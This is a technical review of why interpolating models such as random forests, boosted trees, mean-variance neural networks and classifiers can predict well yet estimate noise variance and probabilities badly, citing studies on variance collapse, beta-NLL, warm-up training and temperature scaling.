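Centred forests fail because their cuts ignore where the cases lie. Trees deep enough to separate all the cases also have many empty leaves, which predict zero, and the chance that a new case lands in one does not vanish as the number of cases grows. Median forests avoid empty leaves. In their error bound, the noise term is proportional to σ²(log₂ n)^(−(d−1)/2) for n cases and d inputs, so it shrinks slowly. With five inputs, going from a thousand cases to a million reduces it only by a factor of four. With one input it does not shrink at all, because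 the trees are identical.

Arnould and colleagues also measure the region where a prediction depends on only one training case. For a median forest with infinitely many trees, n cases and d inputs, the region's expected share of the input space is at most 2(2/n)^(d−1), or 0.4% with two inputs and 1,000 cases. This share must go to zero for the excess risk to do so, but that is not sufficient, since predictions elsewhere could still rely on only a few cases. For standard forests, the evidence comes from four simulated models with up to 50,000 cases and 2,000 trees. The excess risk fell towards zero with and without the bootstrap, so interpolation did not prevent accurate predictions. Arnould and colleagues still think interpolation can slow the improvement with more data.

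Averaging can also substitute for explicit pruning in median forests. *Impact of subsampling and pruning on random forests* (2016) reports that pruned forests without subsampling perform similarly to full-depth forests with subsampling when both are well tuned. This agrees with Goulet Coulombe's account, although median trees choose their cuts without using the outcomes.

### Do forests predict well because they interpolate?

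Wyner and colleagues argue that forests and AdaBoost work "not in spite, but because of interpolation". Each deep tree fits a mislabelled case inside a thin strip of the input space. The strips differ from tree to tree, so a majority vote leaves the wrong label only in the small area where many of them overlap. Wyner and colleagues call the resulting classifier "spiked-smooth".

They illustrated this with 400 cases, two inputs and labels that were pure noise, 80% of them in one class. The best rule always predicts that class. One nearest neighbour predicted it over 79% of the input space, AdaBoost over 87% and a forest of 500 trees over 94%. In another example, one class was more common inside a circle and the other was more common outside it, and the lowest possible error rate was 10%. The forest and AdaBoost had error rates of about 13%, compared with 18% for a pruned tree and 20% for one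 nearest neighbour. The pruned tree was too simple to follow the circle, while the nearest-neighbour rule let each wrong label affect too large an area.

Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Randomization as Regularization*, object that bootstrap sampling keeps ordinary regression forests from interpolating. They add that a classification forest with a fixed number of trees becomes less likely to fit every label as the dataset grows. This second objection matters mainly for small forests. By the binomial formula they use, about one training case in 200 is missing from at least half the bootstrap samples when there are 100 trees, but only about one in a billion when there are 500.

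Mentch and Zhou propose instead that randomness acts like a penalty on complexity. They compared standard forests, which consider a third of the variables at each split, with bagging, which uses bootstrap samples but considers every variable. Over signal-to-noise ratios from 0.05 to 6, the standard forests had their largest advantage in the noisiest data, and bagging eventually overtook them as the noise fell. They argue that the opposite would be expected if forests succeeded because real data contain little noise. Their experiment tests the effect of choosing variables at random, but not whether local fitting helps, because bagging also averages deep trees.

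*Why do Random Forests Work?* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2024) brings the two accounts together by measuring the weights that forests give to the training outcomes. The paper's forests were grown without the bootstrap on 500 simulated cases. Away from the training inputs, they averaged over more cases when they had more trees or when the trees were more random. The spikes therefore result from the randomness that Mentch and Zhou emphasise. Interpolation itself made little difference to the error on new data, which was nearly the same for forests with 100, 200 or 500 leaves per tree, although their training errors were very different.

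Goulet Coulombe considers smoothing and regularisation incomplete explanations, because a well-tuned ridge regression has similar R² in training and testing and a forest does not. But the bootstrap alone produces this gap between training and test R². An average of nearest-neighbour predictions over bootstrap samples has no greedy splits, yet its training residuals would also be 0.368 times its out-of-bag residuals. The gap is therefore weak evidence about why a forest predicts well. The simulations in which deeper trees did not worsen the forest's predictions are better evidence for implicit pruning.

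Zhou and Mentch dispute that result for very noisy data, where their simulations favour shallow trees. In a separate simulation by Goulet Coulombe, however, the deepest trees predicted best even when the outcomes were mostly noise, although pruning made almost no difference there. Zhou and Mentch also reject the claim by Belkin, Hsu and colleagues that forests show double descent. The claim rests on a curve that treats extra trees as extra complexity, but Zhou and Mentch found on images of handwritten digits that adding trees also reduces the error of shallow forests, which are far from interpolating the data. Goulet Coulombe makes the same criticism, arguing that adding trees increases averaging rather than the flexibility of the fit.

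Averaging can improve predictions even when there is no noise to remove. Curth and colleagues found that forests predicted new cases better than single trees when the outcomes had no noise. A full-depth tree can only repeat one of its training outcomes, whereas a forest can predict values in between. More randomness does not always help, however. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) found in *When do Random Forests work?* that randomising the splits reduced the variance of the fitted model at every noise level they tried but almost always increased its squared bias. At a fixed, moderate noise level, bagging tended to perform better when many inputs were irrelevant, and standard forests tended to perform better when the inputs were correlated.

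None of these accounts fully describes how random choices of variables and greedy splits together shape the leaves of a standard forest. *CART Random Forests as Sequential Allocation over Random Opportunity Sets* (2026) describes a theory of this interaction as "still missing" and proposes one that treats tree building as a sequence of allocation decisions.

### Boosting adds trees to the same fit

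In gradient boosting for squared error, each new tree T_m predicts the residuals left by the earlier ones, and the model adds a fraction ν of that prediction:

f̂_m(x) = f̂_{m−1}(x) + ν T_m(x).

If each tree is fully grown on all the data, it fits the current residuals exactly, so each boosting round multiplies them by 1 − ν, where ν is the learning rate. With ν = 0.1, about 0.5% of the original residual is left after 50 rounds. Boosting usually uses shallow trees, which reduce the residuals more slowly but can also bring them close to zero.

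Adding trees has opposite effects in random forests and boosting. A forest averages separate fits, so more trees average out the differences between them, whereas boosted trees all help to fit the same outcomes. Curth and colleagues found that adding trees lowered the effective number of parameters at new inputs for a forest but raised it for a boosted model, which is why boosting usually needs a stopping point. In Nikolaou's comparison of classifiers with the same training error, gradient boosting had about 13 times the excess risk of the forest.

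Goulet Coulombe adds that boosting can undo its earlier steps. A split in a tree is permanent, but boosting sums its trees, so a later tree can cancel an earlier one. With a small learning rate ν and many rounds, boosting comes close to fitting all its terms jointly. This weakens the protection that greedy fitting gives to early steps and makes models trained on different subsamples more alike.

Unlike boosting that fits residuals, AdaBoost can keep adding different trees after its training error reaches zero, because it gives more weight to the cases it has misclassified. Wyner and colleagues ran it on 5,000 cases with 20 inputs and purely random labels, 20% of them in the minority class. It put 14% of new cases in that class after nine rounds, 1.75% after 100 and 0.08% after 1,000. They recommend many rounds with deep trees and no early stopping, and interpret the later rounds as a form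 of averaging. Their evidence concerns predicted classes and does not carry over to boosting with squared error, which has nothing left to fit once the residuals are zero.

For regression, Goulet Coulombe proposes Booging, which averages 100 boosted models, each trained on a random subsample of the cases and well past its best stopping point. To make the models differ more, Booging also drops some inputs at random and adds noisy copies of others. The table compares its test R² with that of single boosted models.

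| Data | One model, overfitted | One model, tuned | Booging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Red wine quality | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Simulated outcomes, 60% noise | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| US GDP growth, two quarters ahead | −0.56 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Bike sharing | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

Averaging mostly removed the need to search for a stopping point, except on the bike-sharing data, where Booging did worse than even the overfitted single model. In the simulations, boosted ensembles also fell slightly short of the benchmark with new samples when the noise was strong.

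Boosting's training residuals are not a safe basis for estimating variance, even after tuning or averaging. On the simulated data with 60% noise, the tuned model's training residuals contained 52% of the variation, close to the true share. On similar data with 30% noise, they contained only 5%, a sixth of the noise, although the model's test R² of 0.65 was close to the maximum of 0.70. A boosted model can therefore predict well even when it stops long after fitting most of the noise. For Booging, which averages boosted models, the training residuals contained 6% of the variation on the data with 60% noise, so a variance estimate from them would be a tenth of the true value.

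## Networks trained to predict a mean and a variance: why the variance collapses

The models described so far predict only a mean, and any variance estimate comes from a separate second step. A mean–variance network outputs both a mean m(x) and a variance v(x) for each input x. David Nix and Andreas Weigend proposed this design in 1994, and many current methods build on it. When both outputs are trained on the same cases, the predicted variance shrinks towards zero as the mean starts to fit the noise. This failure is known as variance collapse.

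### The Gaussian loss

Training treats each outcome y as a draw from a normal distribution with mean m and variance v. The loss is the negative logarithm of that distribution's density at y, apart from a constant:

L = ½[log v + (y − m)²/v].

The second term is the squared error, which counts for more when the predicted variance is small. The first term stops the network from lowering its loss by predicting an enormous variance everywhere. Training adjusts the two outputs using the gradients

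∂L/∂m = (m − y)/v  and  ∂L/∂v = [v − (y − m)²]/(2v²).

The gradient with respect to v is zero when v equals the squared residual, (y − m)², so this is the best variance for a single training case. With this variance, the loss is log|y − m| + ½, which falls without limit as the residual goes to zero.

The table illustrates the consequences with numbers calculated from the formula, not from an experiment. The last column applies the same predicted variance to a new case with a squared error of 1.

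| Training residual | Best v | Training loss | Loss on the new case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −1.80 | 47.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | −4.11 | 4,995 |

The training loss keeps falling while the loss on the new case becomes very large. If new errors are normal with variance 1, a nominal 95% interval based on a predicted variance of v = 0.01 contains only about 16% of outcomes. A single variance shared by all cases would collapse in the same way.

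The collapse speeds up as gradient descent proceeds. Once a residual is zero, the gradient of the loss with respect to v is 1/(2v), which is always positive, so every step lowers v. Jordahn and colleagues point out that this gradient grows as v shrinks.

Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023) explain in *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* that the variance can collapse even if the mean fits only one data point exactly, provided the variance output is very flexible. Suppose a network predicts 40 minutes for every bus trip around 8:00, and one trip took exactly 40 minutes. The loss then has no lower limit if the predicted variance can drop to zero at that trip's departure time and stay reasonable elsewhere.

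The expected loss on fresh outcomes has a lower limit. If the expected squared error at an input x is s, the expected loss for a predicted variance v is ½[log v + s/v], which is lowest at v = s. Here s is the noise variance σ²(x) plus the squared error of the predicted mean, so under benign overfitting the best v would be close to σ²(x). The variance therefore collapses because training uses the same outcomes to fit the mean and to measure its errors.

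Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg (2019), in *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks*, showed the variance collapse on 500 simulated cases with noise that grew with the input. The fitted mean was almost perfect, but the fitted variance was far too small. They also used more than 130 years of daily maximum temperatures, where the spread across years directly measures the variance for each calendar day. An ordinary mean–variance network severely underestimated that variance.

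They trace the problem to isolated cases. A single outcome with an unknown mean is not enough to estimate a variance, so an isolated case helps to fit the mean but gives no information about the variance. One of their remedies is to train on batches of neighbouring cases. Another is to alternate between updating the mean and updating the variance, treating the mean as known while updating the variance. However, if the mean already fits the outcomes exactly, there are no residuals left, so alternating cannot recover the noise.

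### Signal or noise

If a single 8:00 trip took 52 minutes, the conditional mean at 8:00 could be 52 with no noise, or it could be 40 with a lot of noise. With only one trip at each departure time, a flexible network can fit the whole record with either a jagged mean and no noise or a flat mean and large variances. Choosing between these explanations requires an assumption about how smooth the mean and variance functions are.

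On its own, the Gaussian loss favours the jagged mean, because a jagged mean can drive the loss to minus infinity. The usual remedy is a penalty on large weights, but this can make the mean too flat. Wong-Toi and colleagues found that even a tiny penalty on the mean could make a constant prediction preferable, because all the remaining variation could be treated as noise through the variance output.

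The bus data illustrate the flat extreme. Suppose that half the trips leave at 8:00 and half at 22:00, and that a strong penalty forces the predicted mean to be the same at both times. Least squares would choose 32.5 minutes, halfway between the true means of 40 and 25. But with a separate variance for each departure time, the Gaussian loss is lowest at about 25.2 minutes, so the network fits the less noisy 22:00 trips and treats the rush-hour delay as noise. It predicts the correct standard deviation of 2 minutes for the 22:00 trips, but about 17 minutes instead of 8 for the 8:00 trips.

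### Two penalties and five kinds of fit

Wong-Toi and colleagues studied this trade-off with one network for the mean and another for the precision, 1/v. They added a separate penalty for each network:

average loss + α‖θ‖² + β‖φ‖²,

where ‖θ‖² and ‖φ‖² are the sums of squared weights in the mean and precision networks. To cover all combinations, they rewrote the objective as

ρ × average loss + (1 − ρ)[γ‖θ‖² + (1 − γ)‖φ‖²].

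Both ρ and γ lie between 0 and 1. When ρ is small, the penalties dominate, and when it is close to 1, almost only the Gaussian loss remains. The parameter γ is the share of the penalty applied to the mean network.

Across simulated and real datasets, the fits fell into five groups:

| Penalties | Fitted mean | Fitted variance |
|---|---|---|
| Very strong overall | Nearly constant | Nearly constant |
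| Strong, mostly on the mean | Nearly constant | Adapts to the large residuals |
| Weaker, with almost none on the precision | Does not interpolate | Matches individual residuals, producing spikes |
| Very weak overall, or almost none on the mean | Passes close to every outcome | Close to zero |
| Intermediate on both | Follows the main pattern | Follows changes in the noise |

Only the last group is useful, and it covers a fairly narrow range of penalties. Some of the boundaries between groups are sharp, so a small change in a penalty can turn a flat mean into an interpolating one. Near these boundaries, networks with identical penalties but different random starting weights sometimes ended up in different groups.

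Wong-Toi and colleagues tested whether these patterns depend on the type of network by replacing the two networks with arbitrary smooth functions and penalising the functions' average squared slopes. They call this version a field theory, after a method from physics. Its numerical solutions showed the same groups but varied much less between runs than the networks did.

*On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* (Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues, 2025), an extended version of this work, proves that the field-theory objective has no lower bound if only one of the two functions has a penalty. The proof uses a smooth mean that passes through every outcome and a constant precision C. The residuals and the slope of the precision are then zero, and the slope penalty on the mean is fixed. Only the term −(ρ/2) log C changes with C, and it decreases without bound as C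 grows.

The same choice of functions still leads to collapse when both slope penalties are positive, because a constant precision has no slope to penalize, so the two penalties are not enough to prevent collapse in this version. The proof that a best fit exists rules out collapse by assuming an upper limit on the precision.

Penalties on the weights are different, because a high precision then needs large weights. Suppose the mean interpolates and the precision is a single penalised constant C. Minimising −½ log C + βC² gives C = 1/(2√β), or a variance of 2√β. With β = 0.0001, the network predicts a variance of 0.02, whether the true noise variance is 1 or 100. A penalty on the precision can keep the estimate above zero without making it accurate. An accurate estimate also requires a penalty or other restraint on the mean, so that noise remains in the residuals.

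### Large variances can stop the mean from learning

A second failure starts with predicted variances that are too large. The gradient for the mean is (m − y)/v, so a case with a high predicted variance has little influence on the mean. *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) showed how this can keep a network from learning even a simple curve.

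The data followed y = 0.4 sin(2πx) plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. A network trained on squared error reached the best mean after about 100,000 updates, but one trained on the Gaussian loss still fit poorly after 10 million.

The network first learned roughly the best straight line and raised its predicted variance to match the remaining errors. It then began to fit the curve in one part of the input range, where the predicted variance fell, giving those cases far more weight than the others. The average squared error is about 0.08 where the network misses the curve completely and 0.0001 where it fits perfectly. If v matches these errors, the same residual has 800 times as much influence in the well-fitted region. Seitzer and colleagues call this the "rich get richer" effect and compare it to drawing training cases with probability proportional to 1/v.

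*Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026) derives the same gradients for imbalanced regression, where some ranges of outcomes are rare, and calls the effect "optimization laziness".

Giving noisy cases less weight is sensible if the predicted variance measures noise. A trip at 22:00, where the noise variance is 4, gives a more precise estimate of its conditional mean than a trip at 8:00, where the variance is 64. Early in training, however, v may be large only because the network has not learned the mean yet. For example, Seitzer and colleagues found that a network predicting how a simulated object moves assigned high uncertainty to a fraction of the cases and learned little from them, although these cases contained the most important physical interactions.

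In the sine example, the mean misses the signal, so v is too large. This is the opposite of variance collapse, in which v is too small because the mean fits the noise.

### Restoring the weight of poorly fitted cases

Seitzer and colleagues propose a loss called β-NLL, where NLL stands for negative log-likelihood. It multiplies each case's Gaussian loss by v^β, treating this factor as a constant when computing gradients. (This β is unrelated to the penalty β above.) The gradient for the mean becomes

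(m − y)/v^(1−β).

Setting β = 0 gives the ordinary Gaussian loss, and setting β = 1 gives the same gradient for the mean as squared error. The recommended starting point is β = 0.5, which reduces the difference in influence in the sine example from 800-fold to about 28-fold.

In the object-movement task, β = 0.5 lowered the root-mean-square error from 0.0192 to 0.0064, slightly below the 0.0068 from training on squared error alone. But on a small dataset about the resistance of yacht hulls, it raised the error from 1.22 to 2.35, while training on squared error alone gave 0.78.

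β-NLL does not prevent the variance from collapsing. The best v for a training case is still its squared residual, and when the residual is zero, the gradient for v is ½v^(β−1). For β = 1 this is always ½, so the pull towards zero no longer accelerates, but it does not stop either.

Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, protect the mean completely. They make two changes to a network in which both outputs share the early layers:

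- They multiply the gradient for the mean by v, which turns it into the squared-error gradient m − y.
- They block the variance gradient from changing the shared layers.

The mean then goes through exactly the same updates as in a network that predicts only a mean, given the same random numbers. Stirn and colleagues call such a model faithful. No single change was enough in their experiments.

The table gives their root-mean-square errors on held-out cases, with outcomes scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The first column applies to both the faithful model and a network trained only on squared error, since they predict identical means.

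| Data | Faithful or squared error | Gaussian loss | β-NLL, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval propulsion | 0.025 | 0.533 | 0.159 |
| Yacht hulls | 0.023 | 0.657 | 0.023 |
| Concrete strength | 0.265 | 0.315 | 0.269 |
| Superconductors | 0.326 | 0.388 | 0.327 |
| Red wine quality | 0.769 | 0.769 | 0.769 |

Joint training with the Gaussian loss can make the predicted mean much less accurate, or not harm it at all. Jordahn and colleagues generally did not see this failure when they trained networks until the mean had converged. On QM9, a dataset of small molecules, joint training raised the mean absolute error for internal energy from 5.59 to 6.00 but lowered it for the energy of the highest occupied orbital from 26.6 to 25.4. Stopping too early may explain some of the earlier results, but not the sine example, where 10 million updates were not enough.

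A network that predicts the mean accurately can still estimate the variance badly. On the Boston housing data, the faithful model had the lowest squared error that Stirn and colleagues measured, but its average log-likelihood on held-out cases was −17.4 (higher is better). Ordinary joint training reached −2.0, and assigning every case a variance of 1 reached −0.97. This is consistent with variance collapse, since the faithful scheme does nothing to keep the mean from fitting the noise.

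The shared layers also limit the scheme, because training them for the mean alone may discard information that the variance output needs. Jordahn and colleagues give an example with two inputs, in which the mean depends only on the first and the noise only on the second, so training may discard the second input. The mean also matches that of a squared-error model, so it can't improve by giving less weight to noisy cases, as β-NLL sometimes did on data from gene-silencing experiments.

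Another approach, which *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) adopts from Immer and colleagues, is to have the network predict m/v and −1/(2v) instead of m and v. The gradient for the first output is then m − y, without the division by v that slows learning. But the loss is still the same function of m and v, so it still has no lower limit when a residual is zero.

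Some methods replace the normal distribution with Student's t-distribution, which allows for uncertainty about the variance itself and penalizes overconfidence less. A prediction with scale 0.1 and 3 degrees of freedom has a loss of about 4.9 for an error of 1, compared with 47.7 under the Gaussian loss. Seitzer and colleagues found that such methods generally gave better likelihoods than β-NLL but less accurate means, except on some small datasets. A network that fits the training targets exactly can still lower the training loss without limit by shrinking the scale toward zero, unless something else constrains the scale.

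None of these methods has clearly replaced the others. *CAAL* (2026), a paper on atmospheric data, compares its own training objective with β-NLL, the faithful scheme and a natural-parameter method similar to Immer's.

### Warm-up and separate penalties

Nix and Weigend recommended a warm-up that trains the mean first, with the variance held constant. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2023), in *Optimal Training of Mean Variance Estimation Neural Networks*, found that many later users had skipped it. During the warm-up, all residuals have equal weight, so poorly fitted regions keep their influence. By the time the variance starts to change, the mean is reasonable. In their version of the sine experiment, a warm-up was enough for the network to learn the curve.

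Their second explanation for the failure without a warm-up is that the Gaussian loss can have several local minima. For example, a model might be fitted to 100 outcomes with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, and another 100 with mean 5 and standard deviation 0.1. It can choose a separate variance for each group but must use one mean, m, for both. The average loss has a local minimum of about 0.70 near m = 2 and a lower one of about −0.10 near m = 5. The loss rises to 0.93 between them, so gradient descent that starts near m = 2 stays there.

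Sluijterman and colleagues also recommend separate penalties for the mean and variance, because one function may be smoother than the other. For example, if the noise is the same everywhere, the variance should be constant even if the mean is complicated. They tested both ideas with small networks, choosing the penalties by cross-validation. The table gives the root-mean-square errors for the two datasets with the largest differences.

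| Training | Energy, equal penalties | Energy, separate penalties | Yacht, equal penalties | Yacht, separate penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warm-up | 2.20 | 0.47 | 8.87 | 3.31 |
| Warm-up, then both outputs | 0.85 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Warm-up, then variance only | 0.81 | 0.60 | 1.12 | 0.71 |

Both changes helped a great deal here, but neither made a clear difference on the Boston housing data. The best penalty on the variance was usually similar to the penalty on the mean or about ten times larger, and never smaller. When a full search would take too much computation, Sluijterman and colleagues suggest penalising the variance ten times as strongly as the mean.

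A warm-up, which trains only the mean at first, addresses slow learning of the mean but not variance collapse. If it lasts until the mean interpolates the training data, no residuals are left for fitting the variance. Wong-Toi and colleagues trained only the mean for about the first half of training in most of their experiments, and the variance still collapsed when the penalties were weak. Separate penalties on the mean and the variance can address both failures, because the first can keep some noise in the residuals and the second limits how much the variance differs between regions.

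### Searching along a line

Trying every combination of two penalties takes a lot of computation. With 22 values of each setting, Wong-Toi and colleagues had to train 484 networks for each dataset, before any repeats. They argue that the line ρ = 1 − γ always crosses the useful region, so searching along that line is enough.

Along this line, the ratio of the original penalties is β/α = ρ/(1 − ρ). The two penalties are equal at ρ = 0.5, and at ρ = 0.9 the penalty on the precision network is nine times the other. So the search includes settings close to the rule of thumb from Sluijterman and colleagues.

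Wong-Toi and colleagues compared their line search with β-NLL and with an ensemble of six networks trained on the plain Gaussian loss. They used data from the UCI repository, a standard collection of datasets, and from ClimSim, a large set of climate simulations. For ClimSim, the networks predicted the direct sunlight reaching the surface from 124 inputs, using about 10 million training cases. The table gives the mean squared error and the calibration error, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed frequencies. Lower values are better for both.

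| Data | Squared error: line search | β-NLL | Ensemble | Calibration error: line search | β-NLL | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 0.11 | 0.55 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Housing | 1.22 | 0.32 | 155 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Power plant | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Yacht | 0.008 | 0.014 | 6.27 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| ClimSim | 0.29 | 0.38 | 1.01 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

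The line search gave the most accurate mean on three of the five datasets, including ClimSim. On Housing, its error was 1.22, higher than the error of about 1 that always predicting the average would give on these standardised outcomes. The search probably chose a nearly flat mean there. The ensemble was much better calibrated on three datasets, although its predicted standard deviations were sometimes far too large.

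Wong-Toi and colleagues also measured how far the predicted standard deviation was from the absolute error on each test case. On ClimSim, the average squared difference was 0.12 for the line search and 0.32 for β-NLL. On a simulated sine dataset, the line search's average was 0.7968, the same as its mean squared error. The two are equal when the predicted standard deviation is zero, so the variance had most likely collapsed in the selected networks.

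The selection rule may be responsible. For this comparison, Wong-Toi and colleagues took the midpoint between the setting with the lowest mean error and the setting with the lowest standard-deviation error. They computed both errors on the training data, where an interpolating network can bring both to zero. It would be safer to use errors on held-out data to find the useful region.

Even with a better selection rule, a penalty strong enough to leave the noise in the training residuals could make the mean less accurate when overfitting is benign. Jordahn and colleagues argue that very large networks can keep improving on new cases after they interpolate, and that tuning penalties is often impractical for such networks. Fitting the variance to outcomes not used to fit the mean avoids the need for such a penalty.

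## Classifiers: accurate labels with overconfident probabilities

A mean–variance network needs two outputs because the mean of a continuous outcome does not determine its variance. For a yes-or-no outcome, it does. Suppose the bus passenger records only whether each trip took more than 45 minutes, writing y = 1 for yes and y = 0 for no. The conditional mean is then the probability of a yes, p(x), and the conditional variance is

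σ²(x) = p(x)(1 − p(x)).

If journey times are normally distributed, an 8:00 trip takes more than 45 minutes with probability 0.27, so the variance of that yes-or-no outcome is 0.27 × 0.73, or about 0.20.

A model with accurate probabilities therefore also has accurate variances, because for any estimate p̂ between 0 and 1, the error in p̂(1 − p̂) is no larger than the error in p̂. If an interpolator's probabilities approach p(x) at new inputs, p̂(1 − p̂) approaches the noise variance there, even though the training residuals are all zero.

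Predicting a label requires a much less accurate p̂, since the label depends only on whether p̂ is above one half. A model that gives the 8:00 trip a probability of 0.01 predicts "no", as the best possible classifier does, but its implied variance is 0.01, a twentieth of the true value. Overfitting can therefore make the probabilities and variances badly wrong while the labels remain accurate.

### Why log loss rewards ever larger scores

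A classifier usually computes a score z and converts it to a probability, p̂ = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the recorded label, which is log(1 + e^(−z)) when that label is yes. Once every training score has the right sign, doubling all the scores lowers the loss on every training case without changing any predicted label.

The table shows the effect for inputs where p(x) = 0.8. The numbers come from the formulas, not from an experiment.

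| Score | Predicted probability | Loss on a training case labelled yes | Expected loss on new cases | Implied variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 2.00 | 0.00005 |

All four scores predict yes, which is wrong for 20% of new cases. Only the second gives the right variance, but the training loss keeps falling as the score grows. This resembles variance collapse under the Gaussian loss, except that log loss cannot go below zero. The gradient with respect to the score also shrinks as p̂ approaches 1, while the gradient with respect to a collapsing Gaussian variance grows.

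### What calibration measures

Data contain labels but not p(x), so researchers usually check calibration instead. A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to its predicted class. The classifier is calibrated if, among predictions with confidence c, a fraction c are correct. To compute the expected calibration error, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, weighting each bin by its number of predictions.

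A calibrated model can still have the wrong variance for individual cases. Suppose half the trips leave at 8:00 and half at 22:00, when a trip of over 45 minutes is practically impossible. A model that gives every trip a probability of 0.13 is calibrated, but it implies a variance of 0.12 at both times, when the true values are 0.20 and 0. For any calibrated probability of a yes, the law of total variance gives

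p̂(1 − p̂) = E[p(x)(1 − p(x)) | p̂] + Var(p(x) | p̂).

The implied variance is the average noise variance plus the variance of the true probabilities among cases that receive the same prediction. It therefore equals the average noise variance only if the model gives different predictions to cases with different true probabilities.

### From overconfident to underconfident networks

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) drew wide attention to overconfidence. The researchers trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, the network's log loss on test images got worse while its test error fell from 29% to 27%. They concluded that overfitting can harm the probabilities without harming the predicted labels.

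Calibration error grew as Guo and colleagues made networks deeper or wider. It fell as they strengthened the penalty on the weights, and kept falling well past the penalty that gave the best accuracy. They did not claim that these associations were causal.

They also tested a simple correction called temperature scaling, which divides all scores by a single positive number T chosen to minimise log loss on held-out data. This does not change which class has the highest score, so the labels stay the same. The table gives the expected calibration error before and after.

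| Data | Network | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet, 5 layers | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 110 layers | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| ImageNet | ResNet, 152 layers | 5.5% | 1.9% |

Replacing T with a full matrix of weights raised the first of these errors to 25.5%. With 100 classes, the matrix has about 10,000 entries, enough to overfit the held-out data.

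Not all newer networks share this overconfidence. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) cites evidence that a network's structure matters more than its size, and that recent designs, especially those without convolutions, are among the best calibrated. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that current image classifiers tend to be underconfident on test images similar to the training data. In that study, more accurate models tended to be worse calibrated. On ImageNet, a ConvNeXt model had an accuracy of 86.2% and a calibration error of 0.094, while a Vision Transformer had 81.8% and 0.038. Models that are well calibrated on familiar data may not remain so on other data. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites earlier work in which both accuracy and calibration deteriorated as new data moved away from the training distribution.

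These benchmarks are also a weak test of variance estimation. *Adaptive Cumulative Mass Calibration with Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that standard image datasets such as CIFAR-10 contain almost no noise, so a model that is nearly certain of everything tends to look well calibrated on them. The same model could be badly overconfident about noisier outcomes such as late buses. The usual calibration methods also treat a single label per case as the truth. For cases where people disagree about the right label, *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) proposes calibrating a trained model to the distribution of annotators' labels instead.

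### Overconfidence without interpolation

A classifier can be overconfident without interpolating its training data. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) prove this for ordinary logistic regression in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*. They assume that the data follow a logistic model, the d inputs are independent and normal, and the number of cases n is much larger than d. As n and d grow in proportion, the fitted model is overconfident at every predicted probability between one half and one, by an amount roughly proportional to d/n.

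The overconfidence comes from estimation error in the weights. Inputs with very high scores tend to be those whose scores this error raised, so their true log odds are on average closer to zero than their scores suggest. For d = 100, n = 2,000 and a true weight vector of length 1, a rough calculation shows that about 85% of cases with a predicted probability of 0.90 are positive. The calculation leaves out the tendency of the fitted weights to be too large overall, which widens the gap. In Bai and colleagues' simulations with 100 inputs and d/n from 0.01 to 0.25, the curves closely matched their theory.

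With more inputs than cases, logistic regression can separate the classes perfectly. Without a penalty, no finite weights then minimise the loss, and gradient descent increases the weights without limit. The predicted probabilities approach 0 and 1 however noisy the labels are.

Classifiers are not always overconfident. Bai and colleagues constructed an alternative to the logistic curve that makes a correctly specified model slightly underconfident for predicted probabilities between 0.50 and 0.51.

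In ordinary logistic regression, adding inputs also adds parameters. In *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models*, Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022) instead applied logistic regression to the outputs of a random, untrained network layer. They could then add parameters by adding outputs, while keeping the inputs fixed. They used twice as many cases as inputs, and labels so noisy that even the best possible classifier would be wrong about 33% of the time.

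With almost no regularization penalty, overconfidence peaked at the interpolation threshold, where the model has just enough features to fit every label. Cases with a predicted probability of 0.75 were positive only half the time, so the prediction carried no information. Adding features beyond that point reduced the overconfidence but did not remove it, which shows that more parameters can improve calibration even without more data.

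The penalty that minimised classification error removed the peak in test error but not the peak in calibration error, and the model remained overconfident. The penalty that minimised log loss on new data gave better probabilities but slightly less accurate labels. Clarté and colleagues got both accurate labels and good probabilities by tuning the penalty for accuracy and then applying temperature scaling, which reduced the calibration error at 0.75 to about 0.001. The theory assumes normally distributed inputs and a first layer that does not learn, so this method may work less well for trained networks.

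### Networks that repeat the noise in their labels

Temperature scaling works best when the predicted labels are already good, but interpolating networks often reproduce the noise in their training labels. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) showed this in *Distributional Generalization* with photographs labelled as animals or objects. They relabelled 30% of the training cats as objects, which corrupted 3% of all labels, and trained a network to zero training error. The network then labelled roughly 30% of the test cats as objects but rarely mislabelled other animals. The training labels never distinguished cats from other animals, so the network must have learned that distinction itself.

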